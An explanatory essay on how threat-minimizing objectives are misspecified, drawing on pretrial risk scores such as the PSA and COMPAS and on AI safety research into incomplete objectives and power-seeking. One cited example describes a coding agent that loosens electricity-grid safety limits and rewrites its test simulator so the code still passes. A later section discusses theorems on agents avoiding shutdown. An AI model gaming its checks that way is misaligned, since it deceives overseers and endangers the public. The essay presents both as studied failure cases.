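# Specification errors when AI systems optimize against predicted future threats

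## What is a threat-minimizing objective, and how can it be misspecified?

A threat-minimizing objective is a goal that scores actions by how much they lower the predicted chance or size of a future harm. Courts, police forces and armies all pursue such goals, and now use software to make some of their predictions. A specification error is a gap between the goal a system is given and what its designers or the public want from it. Pursuing a threat-minimizing goal can lead to extreme or unjust action even when the predictions are good, because the goal may leave out something that matters.

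In Albuquerque, New Mexico, for example, a judge must decide whether someone arrested for a felony waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge has scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system promoted by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project of the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool adds up points for nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of missing court and one for the likelihood of a new arrest, plus a "violence flag" that is present or absent. The PSA is a decision-support system, which ranks or recommends options and leaves the formal decision to a person. Whatever the judge does in response to the prediction, from extra reminders about hearings to a GPS tag to jail, is an intervention.

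Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, followed 15,134 felony defendants whom the county's courts released before trial. Prosecutors charged 3 percent of them with a new violent felony while they awaited trial. This is the base rate, the share of a population that would do the predicted thing. Among the 710 people who had both the violence flag and scores in the top category, the figure was 7 percent, so the tool picks out a more dangerous group. But 514 of the 710, or 72 percent, received no new charge of any kind. Judging by charges alone, each of them was a false positive, a person flagged as a threat who would have caused no harm.

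Moore and colleagues call that 72 percent the false-positive rate. Statisticians often use the phrase for the share of harmless people who get flagged, which is about 4 percent in the same data (514 of the 12,388 people with no new charge). Both numbers are correct but measure different things, and advocates on either side can pick the one they like.

A forecast does not determine what to do until someone chooses an objective for it. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) gives two aims for the pretrial stage, court appearance and community well-being and safety, and describes the second as "minimize the likelihood of a person's rearrest". That is a threat-minimizing objective. No real court uses it alone. New Mexico's rules call for the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure safety and appearance. APPR says the PSA should inform conditions of release, not the choice to detain,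 though Moore and colleagues report that many jurisdictions still read the highest scores as a recommendation to detain. The objective is still worth studying in its simple form because that is the form a program can optimize.

### From the harm to the score

The chain starts with the harm people care about, such as somebody being robbed or beaten. No dataset contains all such events, so designers pick a measurable proxy. Here the proxy is arrest, which misses many offences and includes some people who committed none. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y\* for the outcome of interest and Y for the recorded proxy. Everything later in the chain uses Y.

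Next, a model uses what the court knows about a person, X, to estimate the risk R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of a recorded arrest for people with those characteristics. A decision rule then turns this forecast into an action. The simplest rule is to intervene whenever R(x) exceeds some threshold t.

The last link is the action's score. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the standard notation Y(d) for the outcome that would follow if the institution took decision d. Under a threat-minimizing objective, the system picks the d that minimizes the expected value of Y(d) for a person with characteristics x. That expected value is the counterfactual risk, the chance of harm under decision d, whether or not the institution actually took it.

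A person in jail can hardly be arrested on the street, so Y(jail) is close to zero for everyone, including the 514. Under this objective, jail therefore ties with or beats every other option for every defendant, regardless of the forecasts.

### Five faults

The most obvious error is choosing the wrong target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, point out that accurately predicting re-arrest does not necessarily mean accurately predicting re-offence. Besides this measurement problem, an agency's goals may also differ from the public's, which better data would not fix. In their example, police may want to write as many speeding tickets as possible while society wants safer roads.

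An objective can also be misspecified because it ignores the effects of the action. Much of the appeal of prediction comes from problems like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, an example Wang and colleagues take from defenders of the approach. A good forecast is enough for that decision because the umbrella does not affect the rain. But Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail amount because of predicted reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely. Even a benign intervention may not help the people at highest risk. A student whom a model flags as likely to drop out may be moving to another city, which tutoring would not prevent. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish two easily confused rules: acting on people whose risk is high without intervention, and acting on people whose risk the intervention would lower most.

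The system can also shape its own data. Hospital researchers found that a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Zezulka and Genin explain in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that relied on the low score would have withdrawn the care that produced it. When a system's actions repeatedly change the data it later learns from, the process is called a feedback loop.

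A threat-minimizing objective may omit harm to the people the system flags. Moore and colleagues report that people detained before trial lose jobs, housing and relationships, find it harder to mount a defence, and come under pressure to accept a plea bargain even when innocent. Rearrest figures measure none of this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, illustrates the general mechanism with a well-known example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no weight and so even a tiny gain on the task justifies the breakage. One remedy they discuss is an impact penalty, which reduces the system's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires.

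The remaining fault is that the objective sets no limit on means. Adding penalties to it does not create one, because a large enough predicted harm outweighs any finite penalty. A side constraint limits what an agent may itself do, even when breaking the constraint would prevent more harm. A flat ban on jailing people for what a score predicts would be one example. Rules on the use of force contain another limit, imminence, which requires an attack to be so close that waiting would lose the chance to stop it. An objective based only on predicted harm includes neither limit.

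### What a perfect forecaster would still do

Specification errors are easy to mistake for bad prediction, but the remedies differ. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This suggests testing for specification errors by keeping the objective, replacing the model with a perfect forecaster, and seeing which problems remain.

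In this test, a "perfect" forecaster has to know what would happen under each option open to the judge. Zezulka and Genin argue that accuracy becomes ambiguous once predictions influence decisions, because the decision changes the outcome used to check the prediction. If a forecast only had to come true after everybody had acted on it, a forecast of failure that caused the failure would count as perfect.

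If that forecaster is given the goal of minimizing rearrests, the 514 no longer look dangerous, because the case for jailing them rested on a prediction that would be wrong under any goal. They could still be jailed, however, since release and jail both lead to zero arrests for them and the goal doesn't favour liberty when the options tie.

Other problems remain even when the forecaster predicts arrests perfectly. It jails a man whom police would have arrested for an offence he did not commit, and releases a man who will commit an assault that the victim won't report. It also jails a woman who would have been arrested once for shoplifting, because jail prevents that arrest and the objective doesn't count the loss of her job. These are specification errors, and a more accurate forecast only makes them happen more reliably. The asthma mistake disappears, because the forecaster knows how asthmatics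 would fare without intensive care. Feedback is a mixed case. If a system's attention to a person leads to arrests that would not otherwise have occurred, a perfect forecast of arrests will correctly include them.

All written goals are incomplete, but not all are dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, illustrates this with simple algebra. Let G_H(π) be the value of a policy π by the human standard and G_S(π) its value by the specified goal. If G_S = a·G_H + b, with a greater than zero, the two can assign different values to every policy and still rank all policies in the same order, so the mismatch changes no choice. The specified goal is defective when at least one of the policies that score highest on G_S is unacceptable by the human standard. Even then, permissions or other safeguards may keep the system from carrying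 out that policy.

If G_S and the human standard G_H never differ by more than ε for any available policy, the policy that scores highest on G_S falls at most 2ε short of the best policy under G_H. At worst, G_S scores the chosen policy ε too high and the best one ε too low. The condition is hard to establish for every available policy, because an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization finds. The bound also provides little assurance if G_H itself omits an important constraint.

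The harm from leaving jobs and housing out of the court tool's rearrest goal depends on the actions available to officials. The omission does little damage if they use the goal to decide whom to offer a counsellor, but if they use it to decide whom to jail, the resulting loss of jobs and housing can outweigh any reduction in rearrests.

Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that an observed failure should be traced to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, and not blamed on the objective by default. Wang and colleagues describe what looks like a fault of learning. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, so the risk thresholds are badly off and courts detain too many people. Rewriting the objective would not fix this fault, or a fault of execution such as a clerk entering someone else's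 conviction.

Researchers disagree about how much suspicion these systems deserve from the outset. If a system uses machine learning to predict individuals' futures and makes decisions about them on that basis, Wang and colleagues would presume it illegitimate until its developers justify it. Incompleteness alone would not justify that presumption. Their case relies on a review of eight consequential systems, which found at least partial evidence for all seven of their objections in every system. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) are much more hopeful about algorithms in bail decisions. But they too say that the algorithms' value depends on being clear about how predictions link to decisions, specifying what the payoffs cover, and properly estimating what other decisions would have produced.

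### Harm that never happens

That last demand is especially hard to meet when the goal concerns future threats. The harm has not occurred when the system acts, and if the action works it never will. Liu and colleagues describe the general difficulty, which is that the data contain only the outcome of the decision the institution made. In bail cases the outcome that matters most is missing, because when a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses this gap as the selective labels problem.

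If a judge jails a hundred flagged people and police rearrest none of them, the record is the same whether all of them or none of them would otherwise have attacked someone. The objective's score is also the same in both cases.

Acting on a bad prediction sometimes exposes the error. Zezulka and Genin observe that if the hospital had sent its asthmatics home, the deaths would have alerted the doctors. When a court detains someone because of a wrong forecast of danger, no such event reveals the mistake. Moore and colleagues write that people detained needlessly are "largely invisible", while the press names both the released defendants who go on to commit terrible crimes and their victims. Officials therefore hear far more about mistaken releases than needless detentions, which puts pressure on them to detain more people.

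A person predicted to be a threat also has trouble disproving the prediction. They can't offer an alibi, as someone accused of a past act might, because the predicted act hasn't happened. A defendant can point to a finished rehabilitation programme or a record of keeping to conditions, but these are only reasons to expect safe behaviour, not proof of it. New Mexico requires the prosecutor to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence. Under the "rebuttable presumptions" that Moore and colleagues studied, the burden shifts to the defence, which must argue that release would be safe.

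Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes. Moore and colleagues studied people whom the courts had released but whom stricter rules would have detained, which is how we know about the 514. This method covers only people who were released. Base rates have the same limit. APPR's 29.3 percent rate of new arrests in Pierce County is a share of the people released there before trial. Judges in Albuquerque had probably already jailed some of the most dangerous defendants, so we cannot assume that the 72 percent applies to those who were jailed.

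## Why can minimizing predicted threats favour extreme action?

Needless detentions leave little trace, so an institution can easily underestimate the harm they do. A simple rule shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a person will cause some harm, L the loss if it happens, and e the share of that risk that an intervention averts. Let c be the intervention's *counted* cost, meaning the costs the institution has chosen to include, in the same units as L.

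If the institution does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays the cost and some of the risk remains, so the expected loss is (1 − e)pL + c. Acting scores better when

p × e × L > c

or, dividing both sides by eL, when p is above c/(eL). Only p comes from a risk score. The value of e is a causal claim about the intervention, while L and c are judgements of value.

### One forecast, two policies

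In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 100 would carry out an attack. A test flags 90 percent of the attackers (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 attackers and 4,995 harmless people, so only 1.8 percent of those flagged are real threats.

Suppose an attack does 1,000 units of harm and intervening averts 90 percent of the risk. If the institution counts each intervention as 1 unit of harm, it intervenes whenever the risk exceeds 1/900, or 0.11 percent. The flagged group's risk is 1.8 percent, about sixteen times that threshold, so the institution acts on all 5,085 people. If it counts each intervention as 100 units, the threshold rises to 11 percent, and with the same forecast it acts on nobody.

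Suppose the true cost is 100 but the institution has entered 1. It prevents 81 attacks, worth 81,000 units, and records costs of 5,085, for an apparent gain of 75,915. The real cost is 508,500. The population is therefore 427,500 units worse off than if the institution had not used the test, and an audit of the forecasts would find no errors.

The institution's calculation favours acting on the flagged group if it counts the harm of acting on each person as less than about 16 units. Below about 0.09 units, the institution no longer needs the test, because the calculation also favours acting on the 94,915 people whom the test cleared. They include the 10 attackers it missed, a risk of about 0.01 percent each.

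Raising L lowers the threshold, as lowering c does. If c stays at its accurate value of 100 units but an attack does 10 million units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.0011 percent, so the institution again acts on all 100,000 people. The "one percent doctrine" attributed to US Vice President Dick Cheney follows a similar logic by treating a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as a certainty when choosing a response. Correcting the estimates doesn't help here, because they may all be right already. Anyone who still objects to detaining a whole population needs a side constraint, a rule that forbids it whatever the result of the calculation.

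In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) used a survey to try to estimate a realistic value for c. According to The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, respondents weighed the harms of crime and of jail as if they themselves could experience either. Their answers treated even short stays in jail as a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Answers about hypothetical harms are weak evidence, and people who have never been jailed may misjudge what it is like. But the survey at least gives an estimate of a harm that a rearrest target leaves out.

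### How harsh, and for how long

If the forecaster were perfect, the mistake in the population example would not affect the institution's decisions. The forecaster would flag exactly the 100 attackers, each with p = 1. Stopping a certain attack is worth 900 units, so the institution would act on the same people whether it counted the loss from acting as 1 unit or 100. When the only choice is whether to act, this kind of undercounting causes harm through false positives.

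The same mistake occurs when the institution can choose how harshly to act. Suppose that arresting an attacker averts 90 percent of the risk and killing the attacker averts all of it. If the objective subtracts a penalty of 1 unit for either action, killing scores 999 and arrest scores 899, even with perfect foresight. In general, a harsher measure scores higher when its extra protection, (e₂ − e₁)pL, exceeds its extra penalty, c₂ − c₁. If the objective includes no extra penalty, the harsher measure scores higher whenever it adds any protection, however small p is.

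Long time horizons also favour extreme action. Consider a person with a 1 percent chance of attacking someone in each year, independent of what happened in earlier years. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. Detaining the person for the first year lowers this only to 38.9 percent, because 49 years of risk remain. Detaining them for ten years lowers it to 33.1 percent. Life imprisonment or death lowers it to zero.

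Detaining someone for only part of the fifty years reduces risk less than proportionally. The first year of detention removes 0.6 percentage points of risk and the fiftieth removes a full point, because someone detained this year may still attack in year thirty. So if the objective applies the same penalty to every year of detention, the best-scoring sentence is always either no detention or all fifty years. This result follows from measuring risk as the chance that an attack will *ever* happen, even if nobody programs the system to favour severity.

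The objective omits several losses that would reverse the ranking. The most obvious is the person's liberty. With L at 1,000, permanent detention averts an expected loss of 395 units, so it is worse than leaving the person alone if each year of lost liberty counts for more than 7.9 units, which is less than 1 percent of the loss from an attack. Permanent removal also gives up the chance to identify and correct mistakes, and about 60.5 percent of people with this risk would never attack anyone. Harsh measures may also create new threats if the person's relatives or allies retaliate, and an objective that tracks one person's risk leaves those threats out.

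The result also depends on the assumption that the yearly risk is constant. If the risk instead halves every ten years, the 50-year total is 17.7 percent. Detention for the first decade cuts that total to 9 percent, so a temporary measure achieves about half of what a permanent one would.

### When something is missing from the objective

An objective may leave out a harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives what a powerful optimizer would do in that case. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The machine's objective covers only some of these attributes.

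If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could score higher by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a city values safety s and liberty l equally and can reach any combination with s² + l² ≤ 100. The highest total is about 14.1, with about 7.1 of each. A planner that maximizes safety alone ends with 10 units of safety and no liberty, for a total of 10. The city is worse off, but how much worse depends on how low liberty can fall.

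Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually push human welfare down to any given level, however low. First, an attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Second, there must be limits to good trades between attributes, so that pushing any attribute to an extreme makes the world either impossible or worse. Diminishing returns help to produce such limits.

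In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a website that optimizes advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, total welfare rises for a while before it plateaus and falls, so a short pilot of such a system would look like a success. Their theorem does not guarantee a loss if the machine leaves the attributes missing from its objective untouched, or if people keep revising the objective as conditions change.

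In the population example, the objective included the downside of intervening but gave it too little weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. It assumes that the objective includes every attribute people care about and rewards more of each, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Such an objective always leads to an efficient state, one where no attribute can rise without another falling. But any efficient state, including the one people like least, scores highest under some set of trade-off rates. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction could therefore sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

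Cross and colleagues show that such objectives exist but, as they acknowledge, not how often designers would produce one. The odds depend partly on the pattern of errors in the proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when very large errors are common enough, optimizing the proxy harder first stops helping and then does harm. An option can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because its proxy score is much too high, and a wider search finds more options with inflated scores.

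### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to put a lower bound on how much a designer would have to specify to make a very capable agent safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. A goal that scores only whether an attack occurs is consequentialist, since a year without attacks gets the same score whether it came from counselling or mass arrest.

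The paper's running example uses an objective close to threat minimization. An electricity company tells a coding agent to reduce power cuts and to keep passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of power cuts, and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

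In the formal model, each outcome has a true value r\* between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how likely each course of action is to produce each outcome, and picks the course with the highest expected score under a proxy r̂ rather than r\*.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between two benchmarks. The first, V₀, is the best average result from acting with no information about the world or human values, which they compare to an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second, V̄, is the best average result from expertly pursuing a goal chosen without any such information. V̄ is far lower than V₀ in the settings they consider, because an expert, unlike the fallen robot, can rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

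Their first theorem states that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p_max) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about true values. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. σ̄ is the spread of true values when the expert pursues the arbitrary goal. p_max is the chance that a capable agent, if it tried, could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain.

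The 1/p_max factor has the largest effect. Suppose the designer writes a list of safe outcomes and the agent goes down it until it reaches a possible one. If each outcome is possible one time in a million, the list needs roughly a million entries. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

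The theorem rests on strong conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows that environment completely and optimizes perfectly.
- The values of different outcomes are statistically independent of each other and of what is attainable, so that learning that one blackout is bad tells the agent nothing about the next.

A second theorem relaxes the independence condition by sorting outcomes into groups whose members have the same value. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group, such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt", is surely easier to reach than any exact sequence of events inside it.

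The size of the bound also depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p_max is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Designers could easily supply that much, but doing so wouldn't make the agent safe, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents weakened by a penalty for straying from a baseline policy that uses no information. If some baseline policies would turn out better than others, there is always a proxy and a penalty strength that beat V₀, however little information the proxy carries. This too is an existence claim, and it doesn't identify which proxy or penalty strength a designer should choose.

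In that model, a less capable system is safer because it leaves the world mostly unchanged. That assumption fails for an institution that already has power over people. The rule that selected 5,085 people for action to stop 81 attacks needed only multiplication, and a crude score can do great damage if a court or an army always acts on it. Limiting capability works best when the danger comes from what the machine can devise on its own.

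### Thorstad's critique

Other theorems aim to show that agents with almost any goal will seek power, because power is useful for almost anything, including removing threats. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these theorems don't support the catastrophic conclusions people draw from them. His objections are a useful test of the arguments above.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) criticizes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe. If the agent's concern for what happens in one region never exceeds some amount c, it will drain that region whenever doing so gains it more than c elsewhere. This is nearly the same inequality as the threshold rule. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising. The designers set the weight on the human region and could make it large, and the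 model gives no reason to expect that they won't.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Shutdown is a single state that leads to no others, whereas an agent that stays switched on can reach many states. If you shuffle the rewards among all the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour staying on as favour shutting down. Thorstad replies that this reveals little about any actual agent. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, but a crime isn't likely just because most of these options are crimes.

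Thorstad also offers a trick solution, which replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents should now choose to go there. If they would, the threat is easy to fix. If a clever agent would recognise the trick and stay out, then counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour.

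In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of the claim that they will. Tarsney gives a precise sense in which power helps with most goals. But it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the claim is less useful for predicting behaviour than it seems. It is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

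The objection to counting weakens the results of Cross and colleagues, who show that bad objectives exist among the possible ones. It also applies to the independence condition in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, because real designers know that if one blackout is bad, the next probably is too. The objection does not affect the threshold argument, which starts from one known objective and the weights that a known institution put into it.

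Thorstad also argues that sophisticated AI systems would understand human instructions well enough not to exploit a badly worded goal. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. A single conversation is weak evidence of how an agent with real resources would behave. The argument also doesn't apply to a points system like the PSA, which has no moral understanding, so any restraint has to come from the judge.

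### Which assumptions hold for real systems?

Court risk scores meet few of the conditions for a catastrophe. They don't search for strategies, and the judge chooses from only a few options. A court can keep a defendant in jail until trial almost at will, so p_max is near 1. With the other figures used above, Marklund and colleagues' bound shrinks to about 4 bits, and statutes and case law supply far more information than that. Legislators can also change the rules when they see the results. Thorstad points out that designers can choose good weights, but they may not do so.

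The conditions for ordinary injustice are much easier to meet. The threshold argument requires a rare threat, an intervention that works while it lasts, and a penalty for intervening that omits most of the effects on people. Pretrial detention fits well, except that judges are legally expected to weigh liberty and don't have to follow the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model applies partly. Detention can badly damage a detainee's job, housing and family life, but a court that decides one case at a time can't reduce a whole society's liberty to its minimum.

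Thorstad also asks whether a threat is durable, meaning that no simple fix would remove it. When a system undercounts the harm of needless detention, the technical fix is just to enter a larger number. The obstacle is that the people harmed have little say over that number.

A system meets more of the conditions for catastrophe as its range of choices widens. Software that ranks targets from a fixed list is similar in this respect to a risk score used in court. An agent that devises its own operations can find options that nobody thought to penalize, and the designer has to rely on the objective to rule them out. How many it can find depends partly on its permissions. The agent in the electricity example could act as it did only because the company let it edit both the safety limits and the simulator meant to test them.

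## What do reoffending risk scores measure?

The threshold rule takes the chance of harm, p, as given. Courts and probation officers get p from risk scores, which estimate the chance of something narrower than harm, such as a new arrest or conviction within two years.

### From case file to risk band

The best-known American score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts and parole boards consult on bail, sentencing and release. To build such a score, analysts collect past cases, choose an outcome to predict, and measure how closely age, criminal record and other inputs track it. They turn these relationships into weights, then add up the weights that apply to a new defendant. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, has published little about its formula. Attempts to reconstruct it suggest a weighted sum, according to Dyevre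 and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions.

COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10 and groups the scores into low, medium and high bands. The score ranks a person's risk against a comparison group. An 8 means the person falls in the eighth tenth of that group, counting up from the lowest risk, not that they have an 80 percent chance of rearrest. If few people in the group reoffend, even someone with a high score can have a modest risk of reoffending.

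In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice uses the Offender Assessment System (OASys) for prisoners and people on probation. An officer answers questions about the person's housing, work, relationships, drinking and attitudes, and software combines some of the answers with age, sex and criminal record. The assessments inform decisions on bail, sentencing and the type of prison someone goes to. Figures that the civil liberties group Statewatch obtained from the ministry show 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025.

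The predictors described in *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service, revised March 2026) estimate the chance of "proven reoffending", meaning an offence within two years that later brings a conviction, caution or other sanction. Each predictor adds up the weights for its factors and converts the total into a percentage. A brief version uses only "static" factors, such as age at conviction and past offences, which nobody can deliberately change during a sentence. An extended version adds "dynamic" factors, such as substance misuse and temper control.

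The ministry planned to replace OASys in 2026 with Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025) reproduces an answer in which the government told Parliament that a few practitioners in four probation regions were testing ARNS, and that parts of it would roll out nationally from March 2026. The sentence-planning part launched nationally in April. HMPPS introduced updated predictors in March, but staff still score them through OASys. ARNS had not fully replaced OASys by August 2026, when the ministry awarded a £19 million contract to build parts of ARNS over the next three years. The contract notice, which appears in D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026), still states that ARNS "will replace OASys".

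### What the outcome leaves out

The share of offences that arrest records miss varies with local police resources. A conviction is a stricter standard than an arrest, so it counts fewer innocent people as offenders. But it misses more guilty people, for example when a victim doesn't want to testify.

HMPPS acknowledges that its predictors can draw only on sanctions. It tells staff to compensate in their own assessments by considering behaviour that never led to a conviction, including cases where police questioned someone without charging them or a court acquitted them. This can reveal danger that the score misses, but it also gives weight to unproven allegations. Several Black and minority ethnic prisoners told Statewatch that assessors had entered false "gangs" labels in their reports without evidence.

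Unequal policing causes a different problem. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a new offence within two years. Police arrest all the reoffenders in group A but only four in five of those in group B. The rearrest rates are then 50 and 40 percent, so scores that predicted rearrest perfectly would be higher on average for group A, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Offenders in group A also build up longer records for the same conduct, and those records are inputs to the score.

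The real size of the gap is hard to establish. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, note that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. They know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, though the same lack of data makes it just as hard to show that the rates are equal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies that predict missed court dates more, because records of missed dates depend much less on where police patrol.

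A general reoffending score also counts a shoplifting and a stabbing alike. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) gives reconviction figures for adults in England and Wales who left custody or received a non-custodial conviction, reprimand or warning in spring 2023. Within a year, 27.3 percent were convicted of a new offence, but only 5.7 percent were convicted of violence against the person. An official who multiplied the chance of any reconviction by the harm of a violent attack would therefore overstate the expected harm almost fivefold.

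The ministry deals with this by running separate predictors for general, violent, seriously violent and sexual reoffending. The narrower outcomes are closer to what the public fears, but they are much rarer, so they are harder to predict without many false positives.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

The best-known dispute about COMPAS is over who receives those false positives. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with two years of later records, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new offence on record, 45 percent of Black defendants had received such a score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

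Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. By that standard, COMPAS was, if anything, slightly harsher on white defendants.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, citing work by Matias Barenstein, note that ProPublica mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. This inflates the 63 and 59 percent figures but doesn't affect the 45 and 23 percent figures, which ProPublica calculated only among people with no new offence.

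In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how both sides could be right. The false positive rate in any group obeys an identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The terms are:

- p is the group's base rate of rearrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool failed to flag.
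- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no rearrest whom the tool flagged anyway.

The identity comes from counting flags. In a group of n people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)pn of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of mistaken flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)n people who were not rearrested gives the FPR.

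Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both. In group A, police rearrest 500 people. The tool flags 325 of them and about 217 of the other 500, for a false positive rate of 43 percent. In group B, police rearrest 400 people. The tool flags 260 of them and about 173 of the other 600, for a false positive rate of 29 percent. Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A.

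A designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 29 percent and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 57 percent of the people rearrested in group A, compared with 35 percent in group B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

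The identity is arithmetic, so it holds however the police behave, but it doesn't show whether the resulting gap is fair. Northpointe's defence is strongest if the base rates reflect real differences in offending. In the example, though, groups A and B offend equally often, and the whole difference in their false positive rates comes from the 100 offenders in group B whom police never caught.

### What does fairness cost?

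Computer scientists can make a tool treat groups more equally, for instance by having it flag the same share of each group, a standard called demographic parity. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that meeting common fairness standards reduces public safety, because it leads to the release of more people who go on to reoffend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this reduction is overstated, because it is usually measured by treating rearrest as if it were crime.

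They first look for bias in the COMPAS scores that ProPublica published. Using three methods that compare Black defendants with otherwise similar people, they find that being Black raises the score by 12 to 19 percent. This is stronger evidence of bias than a difference in average scores, but it isolates the effect of race only if the data include everything else that affects the score. COMPAS also uses information that few other tools collect, such as parents' criminal history.

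They then train a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the same data. Black people are 2.07 times as likely as white people to be rated high risk in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's output. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that common AI models amplify bias as well as copying it. However, they trained the model to reproduce COMPAS's high and low ratings, not to predict rearrest, so the result is only indirect evidence about how COMPAS treats its own training data.

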